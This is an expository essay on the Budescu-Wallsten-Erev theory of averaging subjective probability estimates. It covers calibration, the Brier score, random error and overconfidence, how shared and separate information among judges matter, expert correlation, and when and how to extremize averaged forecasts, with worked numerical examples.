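# David Budescu and the theory of averaging probability estimates

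## How a probability estimate is judged, and what random error does to it

Many decisions rest on someone's estimate of how likely an event is. Doctors, business forecasters, military planners and seismologists all give such estimates, usually because no one has statistics good enough to replace them. Experts asked about the same event seldom agree, so anyone who must act on their estimates has to combine them, most simply by averaging. David Budescu, Thomas Wallsten, Ido Erev and their colleagues wanted to explain in what way the average improves on the individual estimates, and under what conditions. Wallsten, Budescu, Erev and Adele Diederich set out the theory in *Evaluating and combining subjective probability estimates* (1997), and Ariely, Au and colleagues tested it in *The effects of averaging subjective probability estimates between and within judges* (2000).

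Budescu is a psychologist who studies judgment and decision making. He was at the University of Illinois for many years and later at Fordham University in New York. Wallsten and Erev work in the same field, Wallsten at the University of North Carolina and then Maryland, and Erev at the Technion in Israel.

Statisticians had studied how to combine opinions long before Budescu and his co-authors developed their theory, which begins with a model of one judge reporting one number. (A judge, here and below, is any person or other source that gives a probability estimate.) According to the summary of one of Budescu's research grants on Grantome, a database of research funding, no other approach to combining judgments had depended on a model of the individual judge.

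### Calibration, diagnostic value and the Brier score

A judge is well calibrated if the probabilities she states match how often the events occur. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, give the example of a weather forecaster. If she is perfectly calibrated, it rains on 70% of the days for which she puts the chance of rain at 0.7. If it rains on only 60% of those days, she is overconfident, because her estimate is too far from 0.5. If it rains on 80%, she is underconfident, because her estimate is too close to 0.5.

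Diagnostic value is the degree to which a judge's estimates separate events that happen from events that do not, whatever numbers the judge uses.

Suppose three judges estimate the probabilities of ten events, five of which will happen. Ann gives every event a probability of 0.5. Her calibration is perfect, since half the events happen, but her estimates don't distinguish the events that happen from those that don't. Ben gives 0.6 to each of the five events that happen and 0.4 to each of the five that don't. He sorts the events perfectly, but his calibration is poor because his 60% events always happen and his 40% events never do. Cara gives 0.8 to five events, four of which happen, and 0.2 to the other five, one of which happens. Her calibration is perfect and her sorting is good, though each of her groups contains one event that belongs in the other.

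The Brier score combines both qualities in one number. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over all the events. A lower score is better. Ann scores 0.25. Ben scores 0.16, because each of his estimates misses by 0.4. Cara also scores 0.16, because eight of her estimates miss by 0.2 and two miss by 0.8.

Ben and Cara reach the same score by different routes, and some algebra makes the routes visible. Group the events by the number the judge gave them. The Brier score then equals

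(average squared gap between stated number and frequency in the group) − (average squared gap between the group's frequency and the overall frequency) + o(1 − o),

where o is the overall frequency of the events. The last term is 0.25 here and no judge can change it. For Ben the sum is 0.16 − 0.25 + 0.25, a large penalty for calibration and the largest possible credit for separation. For Cara it is 0 − 0.09 + 0.25. There is a practical difference as well. Somebody who knows Ben's habits can read his 0.6 as a yes and his 0.4 as a no, and so repair his estimates completely. Nobody can repair Cara's two mistakes by rescaling her numbers.

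### Repeatable events and unique events

Wallsten, Budescu, Erev and Diederich argued that which of the two judges is better depends on the event. Events are exchangeable when they belong to a class of similar cases and the decision maker has no reason to treat one differently from another. An insurer of ten thousand similar houses, for example, needs to know how often such houses burn, but not which ones will. If it prices its policies for a 1% fire rate and the actual rate is 2%, it will lose money. Calibration is the proper test of an estimate used in this way.

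Other events are unique. A particular manuscript is either a forgery or not, and there is no agreed set of similar cases from which to calculate a frequency. The decision maker wants an estimate that distinguishes true from false, so the test is its diagnostic value.

The distinction is useful, but calibration still matters for single cases. Brenner, Koehler and colleagues (1996), in *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments*, describe a client whose lawyer puts her chances of winning at 99%. She then learns that when this lawyer expresses 99% confidence, he is right only 75% of the time. Although she has only one case, she may be justifiably upset. If she is deciding whether to accept a settlement, she has to weigh her chance of winning against the sum offered, so the difference between 0.99 and 0.75 matters even though she is likely to win either way. It is also not always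 obvious which kind of event one is facing, because a lawsuit that is unique to the client is one of several hundred to the firm.

### Report equals belief plus error

By the early 1990s psychologists had two sets of findings about probability judgments that seemed to contradict each other. One came from research on how people revise their opinions. In a typical experiment, participants watch coloured chips being drawn from one of two bags and estimate the probability that it is, say, the mostly red bag. Researchers could calculate the correct probabilities, and for each one they averaged the estimates people gave. These averages were generally too close to 50%, which made people appear underconfident.

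The other set came from calibration research, much of it with general-knowledge questions. These researchers worked in the opposite direction, taking each level of stated confidence and counting how many of the answers given at that level were right. People appeared overconfident.

Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, reanalysed three studies and obtained both results from the same data. Only the direction of the analysis differed. To explain how this could be, they proposed that a judge has an underlying belief (their own term was "true judgment") and that random error disturbs it on the way to the number the judge reports:

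report = underlying belief + random error.

A "true" belief did not have to be correct, but in their demonstrations the authors assumed perfectly calibrated beliefs, to see what effect error alone could have.

Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, writes a closely related model as f = t + e, where f is the reported confidence, t the internal confidence and e a normally distributed error with mean zero and variance σ². Earlier work had estimated σ² at between 0.015 and 0.03, which gives a standard deviation of about 12 to 17 percentage points. This is large on a 100-point scale.

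A probability cannot go below 0 or above 1, so when a belief is near 1, random error can move the estimate much further down than up.

For example, a judge considers 300 events. Her underlying belief is 0.9 for 100 of them, 0.5 for another 100 and 0.1 for the last 100. These beliefs are perfectly calibrated, so 90, 50 and 10 of the events happen in the three groups. She reports only 0.9, 0.5 or 0.1, but one report in five slips to a neighbouring level, with the slips from 0.5 split evenly between 0.9 and 0.1.

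| Underlying belief | Reported as 0.9 | Reported as 0.5 | Reported as 0.1 | Mean report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (90 of 100 happen) | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 (50 of 100 happen) | 10 | 80 | 10 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 (10 of 100 happen) | 0 | 20 | 80 | 0.18 |
| Share that happen | 86% | 50% | 14% | |

Random error can make an unbiased judge look overconfident or underconfident, depending on how a researcher groups the events. A calibration researcher groups them by the judge's report. The judge reported 0.9 for 90 events. She believed 80 of these were 90% likely, and 72 of them happen. She believed the other ten were 50% likely but reported 0.9 because of random error, and five of them happen. In total, 77 of the 90 events happen, or about 86%, so she looks overconfident. A researcher on the revision of opinions groups the events by their probability instead. Of the 100 events with a probability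 of 0.9, the judge reported 0.9 for 80 and 0.5 for 20. Her mean report is 0.82, so she looks underconfident.

Statisticians call this effect regression toward the mean. When two quantities correlate imperfectly, cases that are extreme on one are on average less extreme on the other, whichever quantity one starts from. The strength of the effect depends on the size of the error and on where the beliefs lie. Erev and colleagues assumed that beliefs cluster at the two ends and in the middle of the scale, because people know the answers to many questions and know nothing about many others.

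Real calibration curves have the shape the model implies. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, plotted almost 40,000 responses from their own laboratory to questions with two possible answers. Participants in such experiments pick an answer and state their confidence in it, from 50% (a pure guess) to 100%. They are right somewhat more than half the time when they say 50%, and somewhat less than all the time when they say 100%. An error model fitted to these responses reproduced the curve to within about three percentage points.

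### Is overconfidence only an artifact?

If an unbiased judge can look overconfident, much of the overconfidence reported in the literature may have been noise. Brenner and colleagues disputed this conclusion as early as 1996. They accepted that the two ways of plotting the data give different pictures, but denied that the same data could therefore show both overconfidence and underconfidence. The oldest and simplest measure, mean confidence minus the overall proportion correct, is the same whichever variable goes on which axis. They argued that if an analysis of slopes gives contradictory answers, the slope is the wrong index. The simple measure also showed overconfidence in their own data. When Stanford students predicted how other students had answered a personality questionnaire, their average confidence was 72.1%, but only 59.6% of their predictions were right.

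Lyle Brenner criticized the 1994 paper in *Should observed overconfidence be dismissed as a statistical artifact?* (2000), arguing that the error account explains away real overconfidence. Harvey had raised a related concern in *Confidence in judgment* (1997), that those who called overconfidence a regression effect seemed to mean something quite different by the word from what cognitive psychologists had set out to explain.

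In the example above, Brenner's preferred measure correctly shows no bias, because the mean of all 300 reports is 0.50 and 150 of the 300 events happen. But most of the disputed experiments used the half scale from 50% to 100%. On that scale, the same judge's report of 0.1 becomes 90% confidence that the event will not happen, and her mean confidence is 74.0%. If she chooses her answers using her reported probabilities, which include the random error, 71.3% of them are right and she appears overconfident by 2.7 points. If she chooses using her underlying beliefs and the error enters only when she states her confidence, 76.7% are right and she appears underconfident by 2.7 points. Random error can therefore shift the mean as well as the slope, and the direction of the shift depends on where in the process the error enters.

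Wallsten, Erev and Budescu replied to Brenner in the same volume of *Psychological Review*, under the title *The importance of theory*. The half-scale case suggests why a theory is hard to do without, since a gap of 2.7 points can have opposite meanings under different accounts of how people produce their numbers. Brenner still has a point about size, because the gap in the Stanford study was 12.5 points, and the slips in the example already have a variance of 0.032, slightly above the top of the range that Merkle cites. But harder questions would widen the gap that error alone can produce, because more beliefs would lie near 50%, where a slip can only raise the stated confidence, so the share of the gap due to bias cannot be determined from the raw gap alone.

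By then Budescu and his co-authors had already built a method for estimating how much overconfidence random error explains. In Part I of *On the importance of random error in the study of probability judgment*, Budescu, Erev and Wallsten (1997) developed the error theory further and claimed that error may partly account for over- and underconfidence. In Part II, Budescu, Wallsten and Au (1997) examined the part that error does not explain. They drew on the Stochastic Judgment Model, an earlier model by Wallsten and Claudia González-Vallejo of how a variable inner confidence becomes a response. Their method is to calculate how much overconfidence a perfectly calibrated judge would show if her reports contained random error, and compare that figure with the overconfidence in the data. The judge in the example should see 86% of her 0.9 events happen. If only 75% did, error would account for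 four points of the 15-point shortfall and bias for the other eleven.

Budescu, Wallsten and Au applied the method to a new study and found clear overconfidence beyond what random error would produce. They did so three years before Brenner's critique, so it is hard to accuse them of dismissing overconfidence, even if some of their readers did. The study did not settle how common real overconfidence is. Juslin and colleagues count it among several that found overconfidence with difficult questions, but in their own review of experiments with two-answer general-knowledge questions they found very little support for a bias in how people process information. Merkle adds that the error term in models of this family can absorb a number of systematic biases, so a good fit is weak evidence that the errors are random.

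Wright and colleagues summarise a sizeable literature as showing that random error explains much, but not all, of the observed miscalibration. Their analogy of two faulty metre rules fits the systematic and random components of error. One rule is really 99 cm long, and the other is elastic, so its length changes between measurements. Averaging many readings reduces the error from the elastic rule but not the error from the short one.

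## What averaging improves when judges share information and when they do not

Each judge may know something that the others do not, so averaging their estimates can pool their knowledge as well as cancel their errors. In 1997 Wallsten, Budescu, Erev and Diederich worked out when averaging does both and when it only cancels errors.

Whether or not judges share information, the squared error of their average estimate for any event equals their mean squared error minus the variance of their estimates. Suppose two judges give 0.9 and 0.3 to an event that happens. Their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.49, with a mean of 0.25, while their average estimate, 0.6, has a squared error of 0.16. The difference of 0.09 is the variance of the two estimates. The Brier score of an average can therefore never be worse than the judges' mean score, though it can easily be worse than the best judge's. Whether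 the improvement is in calibration or in diagnostic value depends on what information the judges share.

### The two theorems

As Broomell and Budescu (2009) restate the model in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, judge j reports

X_j = h_j(U_j, E_j),

where U_j is her underlying belief, E_j is random error, and h_j is a function that rises with both. Belief plus error is the simplest function of this kind. Because the function can differ from judge to judge, two people with the same belief may habitually report different numbers.

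If the judges have separate information, one judge's estimate gives no further clue to another's once you know whether the event is true. The papers call this conditional pairwise independence. Good judges' estimates are still correlated over a set of events, but only because each judge tends to give higher numbers to true events.

The argument also assumes that judges, on average, give higher probability estimates to true events than to false ones. Johnson, Budescu and Wallsten (2001) state the theorem in *Averaging probability judgments* that, under these conditions, the average becomes perfectly diagnostic as the number of judges goes to infinity.

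Let m₁ be the expected report for a true event and m₀ the expected report for a false one, and let σ² be the variance of a single report around its expected value. Given whether the event is true, the judges' reports do not covary, so the average of J reports has variance σ²/J. Its expected value is still m₁ or m₀. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that the average is more than d from its expected value is at most σ²/(Jd²), which shrinks to zero as J grows. With enough judges, nearly all averages are therefore close to m₁ for true events and m₀ for false ones, and a cutoff halfway between m₁ and m₀ separates them.

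The Marquis de Condorcet proved a similar result about votes in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* opens with his theorem, in which independent and competent voters choose between two options, and the probability that the majority is right rises towards one as the group grows. The theorem about probabilities does not require judges to be on the right side of 0.5. If they all exaggerate, so that averages settle at 0.9 for true events and 0.7 for false ones, a majority will call every event likely, but the averages will still separate true events from false ones perfectly. However, the decision maker has to know where to put the cutoff, and for a unique event there may be no past record to learn it from.

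Judges who share information all have the same underlying belief, and their estimates differ only by independent random error. If the errors cancel, the average converges on that belief, so it is well calibrated if the belief was and keeps any bias the belief had. According to Broomell and Budescu, Wallsten and Diederich (2001) showed in *Understanding pooled subjective probability estimates* that averaging does not improve diagnostic value in this case. That holds when the average is compared with the shared belief, whose diagnostic value it cannot exceed however many judges are added. The average does separate events somewhat better than a single judge's noisy report, because random error blurs a judge's ranking of events.

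### A worked example

An event has a prior probability of 0.5, and each judge receives a signal that is right 70% of the time. By Bayes' rule, she reports 0.7 if her signal favours the event and 0.3 if it does not, so she is perfectly calibrated.

If each judge has her own signal and the event is true, about 70% of them report 0.7 and 30% report 0.3. The average tends to 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If the event is false, it tends to 0.42.

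If instead all the judges receive the same signal, they all believe 0.7 or all believe 0.3. If their reports scatter around that belief with a standard deviation of 0.15, which is within the range Merkle cites, the average tends to 0.7 or 0.3 as the number of judges grows.

| Judges | Separate signals: average on the right side of 0.5 | Separate signals: Brier score | Shared signal plus error: average on the right side of 0.5 | Shared signal plus error: Brier score |
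|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0.210 | 66% | 0.233 |
| 3 | 78% | 0.188 | 70% | 0.218 |
| 5 | 84% | 0.183 | 70% | 0.215 |
| 9 | 90% | 0.180 | 70% | 0.213 |
| No limit | 100% | 0.176 | 70% | 0.210 |

With separate signals, a large crowd identifies every true event, but its Brier score levels off at 0.176 because it gives those events a probability of only 0.58. The underconfidence is severe even in small groups. If six of nine judges report 0.7 and three report 0.3, the average is 0.57. But each signal multiplies or divides the odds by 7/3, so three more signals for the event than against it give odds of about 12.7 to 1, a probability of 93%. Each judge was reasonably cautious because she had only one signal, but averaging preserves that caution even though the group has nine. This is the case for extremizing the average, which means moving it closer to 0 or 1.

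When judges share the same signal, their average estimate is well calibrated, so events that receive an average of 0.7 happen 70% of the time. But the average of a thousand judges falls on the correct side of 0.5 no more often than the estimate of one judge who reports the signal without error.

The errors cancel in this example, but they cannot cancel fully near the ends of the scale. If many judges share the beliefs of the judge with 300 events, and her tendency to slip, their average for the events they believe 90% likely approaches her mean report of 0.82. When she alone reported 0.9, the events happened 86% of the time. Averaging therefore turns a four-point overconfidence into an eight-point underconfidence. The Brier score over all 300 events still improves, from 0.175 to 0.148, because slips no longer mix up events that she believed 90% likely with events that she believed 50% likely.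 Shared information thus guarantees better calibration only if the errors average out to zero.

### What the tests found

The 1997 paper included a reanalysis of two existing data sets. Ariely and colleagues then tested three predictions in two studies. They predicted that the average of conditionally independent estimates would be highly diagnostic, and that the average of estimates differing only by random error might be "well calibrated". The third prediction contrasted averages across different judges with averages of one judge's repeated estimates. Real judges seldom meet either ideal condition, so they examined how well the predictions held as conditions became less ideal and as the number of judges grew. The predictions proved robust, and averaging the estimates of as few as two to six judges improved them substantially.

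The example suggests why so few judges are enough. With either kind of information, the distance between the Brier score and its limit shrinks in proportion to 1/J, so averaging two judges achieves half of the eventual improvement and averaging six achieves five sixths. Diagnostic value can keep rising for longer. With separate signals, going from five judges to nine barely changes the Brier score, but it raises the share of averages on the right side of 0.5 from 84% to 90%.

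Johnson and colleagues used simulations to study averaging when judges are not conditionally independent. Dependence slowed the approach to perfect diagnostic value, but the eventual result changed relatively little under a wide variety of conditions.

Whether a large crowd still gets every question right depends on how the judges are dependent. Suppose each judge is still right 70% of the time overall, but 80% of judges get a correct signal on half the questions and 60% do on the other half. The judges are dependent because they tend to fail on the same questions. A large enough crowd still gets every question right, since most judges get a correct signal on each one. Now suppose that 80% of judges get a correct signal on four questions in five, and only 30% do on the fifth. Individual accuracy is again 70%, and the correlation between two judges' signals, given the truth, is only 0.19.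 Yet the crowd will never be right on more than about 80% of the questions, because on the rest, adding judges makes the crowd more likely to choose the wrong answer.

Ariely and colleagues' own data included misleading questions. Sixty-four students at the University of North Carolina gave probabilities from 0% to 100% to statements about which of two large American cities had more inhabitants. Litvinova, Herzog and colleagues reanalysed these data in *How the “Wisdom of the Inner Crowd” Can Boost Accuracy* and found that fewer than 40% of the students were right on 22% of the questions in one format and 32% in another. The students shared a misconception on questions like these, and recruiting more students would not have removed it.

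### Asking one judge twice

The students judged the same statements again later in the session. One person asked twice knows much the same things both times, which comes close to the case of shared information, so averaging her two estimates should mainly reduce random error. Ariely and colleagues found only a small benefit compared with averaging over different people, and they attributed this to the greater redundancy of one person's judgments.

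Litvinova and colleagues studied the question using three data sets: the city judgments; an experiment by Asher Koriat in which 50 students at the University of Haifa compared lines and shapes twice, a week apart; and a new online experiment in which 256 Americans answered 25 general-knowledge questions twice. The median correlation between a person's first and second confidence judgments ranged from 0.5 to 0.85 across the data sets.

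Averaging the two judgments improved on the first in every case. The effect sizes, in Cohen's d, were 1.0 and 1.3 for the two formats of the city questions, about 0.7 for both lines and shapes, and 0.35 for people who just answered the general-knowledge questions again. These values are compatible with the small benefit that Ariely and colleagues reported, because Cohen's d measures a difference relative to its spread among participants, and a small gain that nearly everyone shares therefore produces a high value. The squared-error identity guarantees that the average will beat the first judgment if the first and second are equally accurate.

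Most of the gain came from reduced bias, perhaps partly because people sometimes change their answers. Someone who is 90% sure that Sofia is the capital of Bulgaria, and later 70% sure that it is the capital of Romania, has given Bulgaria probabilities of 0.9 and then 0.3. The average of 0.6 expresses less confidence than either answer, and so reduces overconfidence.

The researchers also tried keeping whichever judgment was made with more confidence. In their simulations, this rule beat averaging only on questions that people had more than a 60% chance of answering correctly. In the real data, it never improved on the first judgment and was usually worse. Averaging is the safer rule because people are poor at recognising misleading questions in advance.

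A second judgment is more useful if it does not repeat the first. Litvinova and colleagues asked some participants to assume that their first answer was wrong, think of reasons why, and answer again. This lowered the median correlation from 0.85 to 0.77. Averaging helped these participants more than it helped people who simply answered twice, with an effect size of 0.28, but the 95% interval ran from −0.02 to 0.59, so the advantage is uncertain. *Reducing the Sampling Dependency Between Visual Numerosity Estimates Improves Aggregated Estimation Accuracy* (Azarov, Sanborn and colleagues, 2025) also reports a gain from less dependent estimates when people judge the number of objects in view. The kind of quantity matters too, since averaging two guesses can help with dates and percentages and do nothing for distances or depths.

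### Why experts agree

Different experts' estimates often correlate as strongly as those of one person asked twice, even though the experts should be more likely to draw on separate information. Broomell and Budescu cite correlations of 0.84 to 0.97 between sports forecasters, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine.

Some of this agreement is harmless, because experts who follow the truth will agree with one another. If two judges' estimates each correlate v with the outcome and have nothing else in common, they correlate v² with each other. For two doctors to reach 0.76 in this way, each doctor's estimates would have to correlate 0.87 with the patients' outcomes, which would be an extraordinary record. Broomell and Budescu likewise found little support for the idea that experts agree simply because they are good judges.

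The loss from such overlap can be large. For J experts with a correlation of ρ between each pair, the equivalent number of independent experts is

n = J / [1 + (J − 1)ρ].

In one study that Broomell and Budescu describe, thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many advertising pages it would sell in a year. The mean correlation between them was 0.60, so they were equivalent to about 1.6 independent forecasters. Adding any number of colleagues with the same mean correlation could raise that figure to no more than 1.67.

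Broomell and Budescu explain the correlations by modeling an expert's opinion as a weighted average of cues, such as test results or past sales, plus random error. In the model, all experts see the same cues. Two experts agree more closely if the cues are correlated, there are more cues, and the experts weight them similarly. They agree less if their errors are large or they rely heavily on a few cues. The correlation among the cues usually matters most. Experts who disagree about which cue is most important will still give similar estimates if all the cues support the same conclusion.

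Broomell and Budescu tested the model on 16 self-described baseball experts, who judged the value of players from four or five statistics. They withheld the players' names so that nobody could draw on private knowledge. The statistics correlated with one another more strongly in some of the four groups than in others.

| Number of statistics | Correlation among statistics | Predicted correlation between experts | Observed correlation between experts |
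|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.88 |

The predictions are close, though the groups were very small. The experts' estimates had a mean correlation of 0.66 with the players' actual value. By the v² rule, if the experts' estimates were correlated with each other only because they tracked the truth, that correlation would be about 0.44, well below the lowest observed. But the design excluded separate information, so the experiment cannot show how much separate information experts have when they do their own research.

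Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Independent Opinions?*, approach the same difficulty from voting theory. They distinguish four notions of independence and argue that which one applies depends on how people form their opinions, including what evidence they all see. People who never speak to each other may still not be conditionally independent if they have read the same misleading report.

Ariely and colleagues concluded that a decision maker can anticipate what averaging will improve by considering how the judges got their information. Agreement alone is a poor guide, because shared evidence can make judges agree as readily as the truth can. Broomell and Budescu note that most people place great confidence in a consensus, and they advise looking instead at whether the experts draw on the same cues or different ones. *How and When to Listen to the Crowd*, an essay on the blog Overcoming Bias,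 suggests that if your friends' information overlaps with yours, you may do better to average your estimate with those of random strangers.

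## When an average should be extremized

The usual way to extremize an average, or move it closer to 0 or 1, works on log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), a scale that has no end points and on which a probability of 0.5 is zero. The log odds of the combined estimate p are multiplied by a factor a, and the result is converted back into a probability q:

log[q/(1 − q)] = a × log[p/(1 − p)], or equivalently q = pᵃ / [pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ].

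A factor above 1 extremizes the average, and a factor between 0 and 1 moves it towards 0.5. With a = 2, an average of 0.7 becomes 0.84, an average of 0.3 becomes 0.16, and an average of 0.5 is unchanged. The formula goes back to Karmarkar in 1978. Peker and Wilkening (2022), in *Robust recalibration of aggregate probability forecasts using meta-beliefs*, list Erev, Wallsten and Budescu's 1994 paper among its early uses.

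The formula keeps the averages in the same order, so it can improve their calibration but not their diagnostic value. Someone who knew Ben's habits could recalibrate his 0.6s and 0.4s in the same way.

### Two reasons why averages are too cautious

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, give two reasons why averaged forecasts are too close to 0.5. One is that the probability scale is bounded, so random error pulls the mean towards 0.5. Suppose two judges both believe that an event is 90% likely, but random error adds 1.5 to the log odds of one and subtracts 1.5 from the log odds of the other. They report 0.976 and 0.668. The mean of these reports is 0.82, but averaging their log odds and converting the result to a probability gives 0.9. The median also avoids this bias, because errors that are as often upward as downward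 leave the middle report close to the belief.

Baron and colleagues say only that averaging log odds "arguably" avoids the problem. Their caution is justified, because whether it does depends on the scale on which the errors are symmetric. If two judges who believe 0.8 report 0.95 and 0.65, the plain mean is correct, but averaging the log odds gives 0.86. The factor needed to undo the pull toward 0.5 also varies with the belief. With errors of 1.5 in log odds on either side of the belief, a mean of 0.82 needs a factor of 1.44 to return to 0.9, while a mean of 0.63 needs a factor of about 1.6 to return to 0.7.

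The other cause is that each judge gives a cautious estimate to allow for what she does not know, like the judges with one signal each, and averaging does not remove this caution. This affects the mean, the median and the mean of log odds alike. Baron and colleagues point out that the median can therefore help, in principle, to distinguish the two causes. If the mean needs a larger extremizing factor than the median, the bounded scale is a likely reason for the difference.

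How much the group knows depends on where the estimates came from. Suppose three judges start from a prior probability of 0.5 and all arrive at 0.7. If their evidence is separate, the correct answer is 0.93, as it was when six of nine signals favoured the event, and the factor is 3, the number of judges. If all three have read the same report, the correct answer is 0.7 and the factor is 1. The average is 0.7 in both cases, so a decision maker cannot tell from the estimates alone which factor to use.

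*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2016) makes the same point with a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Somebody draws a coin and flips it, and it lands heads. Anyone who sees this should put the probability that the coin is two-headed at 2/3. If two people both say 2/3, their combined estimate should stay at 2/3 if they saw the same flip, but rise to 4/5 if they saw different flips of that coin.

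### Why averages of calibrated forecasts are underconfident

Roopesh Ranjan and Tilmann Gneiting proved in 2010 that if several probability forecasts are each calibrated but sometimes differ, any weighted average of them is uncalibrated and underconfident. Satopää and Ungar's *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) extended the theorem to forecasts of any quantity, such as economic output.

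When calibrated forecasts differ, their weighted average is not calibrated. Let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A calibrated forecast's covariance with Y equals its own variance, so the covariance of the weighted average with Y is the weighted mean of the individual variances. The variance of the average is smaller than that, because the differences between forecasts partly cancel. If we fit a straight line that predicts Y from the average, its slope is the covariance divided by the variance of the average, which is greater than the slope of 1 that a calibrated forecast would have. The probability of the event therefore tends to change by more than the average does. For example, with two judges whose separate signals are each right 70% of the time, events with an average forecast of 0.7 happen 84% of the time.

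The theorem holds however the judges' information overlaps, but only if every judge is calibrated. This excludes judges who share one belief and differ only by random error, because a report that contains random error is not calibrated. Under these conditions, the average is too close to the overall frequency of the event, which need not be 0.5. The theorem does not determine how much to extremize.

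### A model of overlapping information

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar wanted to explain how the right amount of extremizing depends on how much the judges' evidence overlaps. Their partial-information model has a pool of many small pieces of evidence, some favouring the event and some against it, and the event happens if the total is positive. Each judge sees the sum of some of the pieces and reports the correct probability given that sum. Judges disagree only because they use different pieces.

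In the simplest version, each of J judges uses a share δ of the pool, and any two of them have a proportion λ of their evidence in common. The best combined estimate is then the average multiplied by

α = γ√(1 − δ) / √(1 − γδ), where γ = J / [1 + (J − 1)λ].

Both the averaging and the multiplication use the probit scale, which replaces each probability with the matching point on a normal curve and behaves much like log odds. The quantity γ is the equivalent number of independent experts, as in the *Time* forecasters example, but with overlap in place of correlation.

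Suppose three judges each use a tenth of the pool and all say 0.7. If their evidence overlaps completely, the combined estimate is 0.70. If half of it overlaps, the estimate is 0.79, and if none does, it is 0.96. The last figure is higher than the 0.93 for separate information because judges with no evidence in common give uncorrelated estimates in this model. Judges with separate information give correlated estimates, since those estimates all depend on the truth.

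Satopää and colleagues also proved that, unless all the forecasts are the same, moving the average slightly away from 0.5 is more likely to improve it than to worsen it, however the evidence is distributed. The proof assumes calibrated judges and a prior of 0.5, and they state that extremizing does not always help. They expect the best amount of extremizing to be larger when there are more judges, or more diverse ones, and smaller when the judges work together or the problem is hard.

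The authors offer their model as a replacement for what they call the measurement-error framework, in which every event has a true probability and each judge perceives it with independent error. They doubt that such a probability exists, and doubt even more that judges perceive it with random error. They argue that, at best, the framework describes people who apply the same procedure to the same data while making "numerous small mistakes".

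That is a fair description of the shared-information case in the 1997 theory, but the theory has a second case, in which the judges' underlying beliefs can differ and the event need not have a true probability. Judges with separate information disagree because they know different things, which is what Satopää and colleagues want a model to allow. Their criticism does apply to anyone who treats all disagreement as error and so stops at the average. The 1997 theory has a different weakness. It describes two ideal cases, but most groups of experts fall somewhere between them, and the theory has no measure of where, which the overlap λ provides.

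The partial-information model leaves out random error. Yet people who answer the same question twice often give different numbers, as Litvinova and colleagues found, although they have learned almost nothing in between. Satopää and colleagues estimate δ and λ from the forecasts themselves, and treat similar forecasts as a sign of shared evidence. Random error makes forecasts less similar, so judges who share their evidence can appear to have separate evidence, and the model will then extremize too much.

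Satopää later allowed for error himself in *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*, where judges report noisy versions of calibrated estimates. He finds that under mild conditions means and medians still fail to use all the information, however many judges there are. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022) analyse methods of combining estimates with a model that includes bias, information and noise. This is much closer to Budescu and his co-authors' position than the 2016 criticism would suggest.

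### Shared evidence and overconfident judges

If three judges say 0.7 on the same evidence and a decision maker extremizes their average to 0.93, her expected Brier score worsens from 0.21 to 0.26, and she would do better to say 0.5 every time. Failing to extremize when the judges have separate evidence worsens the score by just as much, because stating a wrong probability adds the square of its distance from the right one to the expected score. When nobody knows how the judges got their information, neither extremizing nor keeping the plain average is the safe choice.

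Overconfidence is a separate reason to extremize less. The table below gives the correct probability when three judges all say 0.9 and the prior is 0.5. The judges are calibrated in the first two rows but overconfident in the last two, where the events to which each judge gives 0.9 happen only 70% of the time.

| How often each judge's 0.9 events happen | Evidence | Correct answer | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
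| 90% | Separate | 0.999 | 3 |
| 90% | Same | 0.90 | 1 |
| 70% | Separate | 0.93 | 1.16 |
| 70% | Same | 0.70 | 0.39 |

In the third row, the judges' overconfidence almost cancels the underconfidence caused by averaging, so the average needs hardly any correction. In the last row, the average should move towards 0.5. A factor that improves the average for one group of judges can therefore make it worse for another, even if both groups share equally little information.

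A decision maker who has the judges' past records can correct their bias before combining their estimates. Han and Budescu (2022), in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*, discuss a common tool for this, the linear log odds function. It multiplies a judge's log odds by one number, as extremizing does, and then adds another. The added number corrects a judge whose probabilities are too high, or too low, across the whole scale.

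### A majority on the wrong side

Extremizing away from 0.5 makes an average worse if it is already on the wrong side of 0.5, which sometimes happens because of one noisy report. If three judges say 0.4, 0.4 and 0.95 about an event that does not happen, their average is 0.58, and extremizing by a factor of 3 raises it to 0.73. Baron and colleagues considered extremizing each estimate before averaging, which gives 0.49 in this example. That doesn't help when most of the judges are on the wrong side of 0.5.

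Peker and Wilkening looked at 910 judgment tasks, each with about 80 to 100 participants. The tasks covered scientific statements, the prices of artworks, American football and whether the largest city in each US state is its capital. The average estimate was above 0.5 for 263 of the 473 false statements, but below 0.5 for only 21 of the 437 true ones. People seem to have started with a shared inclination to believe what they read. Extremizing pushed all 284 averages that were on the wrong side of 0.5 further from the truth.

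Their remedy is to estimate where the group started and to extremize away from that point instead of 0.5. They ask each participant for a second number, a guess at the average estimate of the others. Suppose the shared prior is 0.7, and the average tends to 0.76 for true statements and 0.56 for false ones. Even for a false statement, then, the average is above 0.5. A participant who believes P should expect the others to average

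0.76 × P + 0.56 × (1 − P) = 0.56 + 0.20 × P.

Someone who estimates 0.8 expects the others to average 0.72, and someone who estimates 0.5 expects them to average 0.66. Only someone who estimates 0.7 expects the others' average to match her own estimate, so 0.7 is the prior. Peker and Wilkening find this point by fitting a straight line to the participants' answers. The method works if, as they assume, evidence for the statement and evidence against it are on average equally strong relative to the prior.

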